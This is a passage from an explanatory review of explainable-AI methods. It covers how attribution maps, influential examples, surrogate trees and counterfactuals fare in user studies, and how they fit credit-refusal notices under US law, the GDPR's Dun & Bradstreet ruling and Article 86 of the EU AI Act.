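Uninformed participants never clearly rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV made them more hesitant about it, but only to a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale. Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV results rejected the faulty model.

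The maps partly explain this. Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a measure on which 1 means identical. For pictures of dogs with the tag added, the maps scored 0.76 for the faulty model and 0.73 for the sound one. The maps highlighted a conspicuous tag whether or not the model relied on it, so an engineer who saw the highlighting could easily have blamed a sound model.

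The influential examples did no better, as participants gave the sound and faulty models the same median rating whether or not they knew about possible shortcuts. In a separate analysis, more of the training examples near the top of the influence ranking contained the shortcut when the model was faulty. But seeing this requires choosing a test picture that contains the shortcut, which is difficult without already suspecting it.

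Other example-based explanations don't depend on influence. The prototypes in Hase and Bansal's study were similar cases that the model used to make predictions, so their benefit may not carry over to examples found after training. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study of image tasks by Giang Nguyen and others, in which attribution maps helped people no more than the nearest training images did.

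*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. The score can show that explanations of sound and faulty models differ, but a user study is still needed to find out whether people notice the difference.

### Reading trees and rule lists

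People have to understand a surrogate's rules before they can use them. In their work on model extraction, Bastani and colleagues tested this understanding with 46 graduate students who had a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about a 31-node tree and five about a rule list, both fitted to a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They could skip any question they couldn't answer within a minute or two.

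The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), even though the tree was much larger. The difference was clearest on a question about which parts of the explanation applied to patients taking arthritis medication, which 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list. A rule in a list applies only if every earlier rule has failed, and readers have to keep track of this themselves. In a second comparison, about a controller that balances a pole on a cart, the difference between a 15-node tree and a set of rules was not statistically significant.

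The study measured how well people read a surrogate, not how well they understood the forest. Bastani and colleagues therefore compared the correct answers according to each surrogate with the forest's behaviour. This was possible for four questions. The tree's answers matched the forest on all four, and the rule list's answers matched on three.

The tree also helped a physician find a possible fault. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it assigned a low risk to those who had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and may have received advice on preventing diabetes. Patients who had not seen a doctor did have a higher risk in the data. None of these diagnoses was among the 40 most important features in a global ranking, because the effect was limited to one group. This is a single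 case without a comparison group, but it shows how an expert can use a tree to find a fault that nobody had already identified.

### Deciding with a model's advice

People who use a model's advice to make decisions need to tell good advice from bad. Following bad advice is called overreliance, and the accuracy of the final decisions can hide it.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the model makes the right recommendation for 90 of them. Without explanations, the officer follows 85 of the right recommendations and rejects 3 of the wrong ones, making 88 correct decisions. With explanations, the officer follows all 100 recommendations and makes 90 correct decisions. Accuracy has risen, but the officer now catches none of the model's errors, so the bank would get the same result by using the model alone.

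A good trial therefore reports separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. It also compares the joint decisions with those of the person alone, the model alone, and the person with advice but no explanation. The experiments above did not measure this. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring argue that approximate explanations can help doctors make more accurate decisions, but this argument would need support from such a trial.

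In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) note that reasonable-looking explanations can reinforce automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much and overlook its errors. In a preliminary study, they asked 14 university students to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that fitted their own reasoning over more accurate rules that the researchers had supplied. If people judge a model's explanations the same way, they may accept a wrong recommendation because the explanation sounds plausible, or reject a correct one because the explanation surprises them.

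Easily understood explanations can also give people false confidence. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 participants four kinds of explanation and tested whether they understood the information provided and whether they recognized what the explanation left out. Participants understood feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary best, but were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Those who did were overconfident. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading.

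The models in that study were a logistic regression and a small decision tree, and the explanations were accurate. The readers misinterpreted them, so a more faithful attribution method wouldn't have prevented the mistakes. A loan officer who sees that income matters most overall might wrongly conclude that it decided a particular application. It makes sense to state such limits next to the scores.

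Explanations don't always increase trust, however. In the dog-breed study, uninformed participants gave the faulty model a lower median rating when they saw any of the three explanations than when they saw only its predictions. But influential examples lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Such general caution can reduce overreliance but also make people reject good advice.

One possible remedy is to have people work with an explanation instead of just reading it. In their main study, with 43 participants, Chen and colleagues compared two editable versions of a decision tree with a read-only version. Both editable versions improved understanding. But the participants' edits also changed the model, so it may have become easier to understand partly because it followed their own rules. This approach suits a team that is still designing a model, but it can't explain a decision that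 an existing model has already made.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

People affected by a decision may want an explanation for several purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three: justification, which concerns the use of the model itself; recourse, which concerns future decisions; and contestability, which concerns a decision already made. An applicant who learns that lower debt would have led to approval has a means of recourse. To contest the refusal, the applicant may need to know what debt figure the bank used, because that figure could be wrong.

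In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, as RegReport's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020) explains. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders cannot rely on a standard checklist if the reasons on it do not accurately and specifically state why they refused credit.

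The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the Act or the regulation, so the duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars.

Feature attribution is the closest match to this duty, because a lender can turn the most negative scores into reasons. The result depends on the baseline, though. For the applicant with high income, high debt and a house, who scored 50, the marginal Shapley values are:

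| Baseline | High income | High debt | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features at zero (score 20) | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Population average (45) | +17.5 | −12.5 | 0 |
| An approved applicant with a house (80) | 0 | −30 | 0 |

The first row contains no reason for the refusal. An approved applicant is a better baseline for a refusal notice because the refused applicant wants to know what kept them from being approved. Conditional Shapley values are unsafe here because they could attribute a low earner's refusal partly to renting, which the formula doesn't use.

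Accurate reasons for a denial may not tell an applicant how to get approved. Compared with an approved applicant, a low earner with high debt loses 40 points for income and 20 for debt, so a notice could correctly give both as reasons. But raising income alone would bring the score only to 50, and lowering debt alone only to 30. Neither would be enough for approval, so this applicant would have to change both.

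A path through a surrogate tree can give a shorter reason, if the lender confirms it on the model. Influential training examples are a poor fit because a list of past loans doesn't identify what in the current application led to the refusal.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The leading decision is now *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

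A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet later gave the customer information indicating very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. It also said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the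 result.

Counterfactuals fit that suggestion well. The bank can change the applicant's debt figure, query the model and report that the score would have been 80. LORE can propose such changes, but the bank still needs to check them on the model. Feature attribution can show which data mattered, but a list of attribution scores doesn't by itself describe a procedure.

A surrogate tree looks more like a procedure, but it may not be the procedure "actually applied". The tree that tests homeownership matches the bank's decision for every real applicant but describes a procedure the bank never used. A tree that provably matches the model on every input would be much safer, if it were short enough to read.

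Influential training examples also raise a privacy problem, because they may contain other customers' data. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal such data or a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

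Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds another right. When an organization bases a significant decision on output from certain high-risk systems, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that the high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies to decisions that aren't fully automated.

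None of the three kinds of explanation is enough to meet this duty. Feature attributions and surrogate trees can help explain how the model reached its score, but they can't show what a loan officer did with it. The bank also needs a record of whether the officer followed the score, overruled it or considered other evidence.

It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Omnibus, an amending law adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

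Article 86 is in a later chapter, so the postponement may not cover it directly. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that every deadline has moved. A bank that relies on the later date should get legal advice on Article 86.

Legal experts have doubts about current explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts to assess explanations of a credit decision made by a random forest. The explanations came from SHAP, LORE and DiCE, which produces several different counterfactuals. The study collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews.

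The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts judged compliance largely by whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. The study is too small to show how common these views are, but it identifies practical problems that a measure of faithfulness would miss.

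### Explanations from an interested party

State and colleagues assumed that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this assumption is unsafe in adversarial settings, such as a refused loan. A bank that expects a challenge has an incentive to provide an explanation that the applicant can't contest. This conflict doesn't arise in cooperative settings such as debugging, where the engineers all want the most informative explanation.

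Their argument has three main steps. First, an explanation must be true for people to use it to contest a decision or do better next time. Second, a complicated model usually has no single true reason for an output, and different methods can give different explanations for the same person. Third, the bank chooses among these explanations, so whoever controls the model can influence what an explanation shows.

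Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing the explanations would solve the problem. They argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and that in more typical cases it would be better to test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They conclude that anyone unwilling to leave the bank this discretion should forbid the black box and require a readable or otherwise constrained model, a position close to Rudin's.

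Some of the difficulty would remain even if the bank were honest. An explanation can refer only to the features that the model receives. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that receives a smoker's age but not their smoking status. An explanation might point to age even if smoking caused the disease.

One reply is that some useful claims don't require a single true reason. If the model and the applicant's other data are fixed, the claim that low debt would have raised the score to 80 is either true or false, and an independent examiner can check it with one query. Bordt and colleagues could object, largely correctly, that the query establishes whether the claim is true, not the explanation, but the applicant still learns from the explanation which claim to have checked.

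Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR, but three years later the Court recognized a right to one for significant automated decisions. A firm can't defeat that right simply by claiming a trade secret. An authority or court can demand information that the customer would never see.

The same case also supports their pessimism, because few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for more than five years. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer adequate information. The firm provided nothing further, and the customer was still trying to enforce the ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

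Bordt and colleagues suggest that an explainer has more reason to be truthful in a long relationship, where a misleading explanation can destroy trust, than in a single exchange, where it may do the explainer little harm. A bank usually deals with its regulator for much longer than with a refused applicant. If the regulator can also query the exact model used for a decision and compare the answers with the notice the bank sent, it has much better grounds than the applicant for relying on the bank's explanations.
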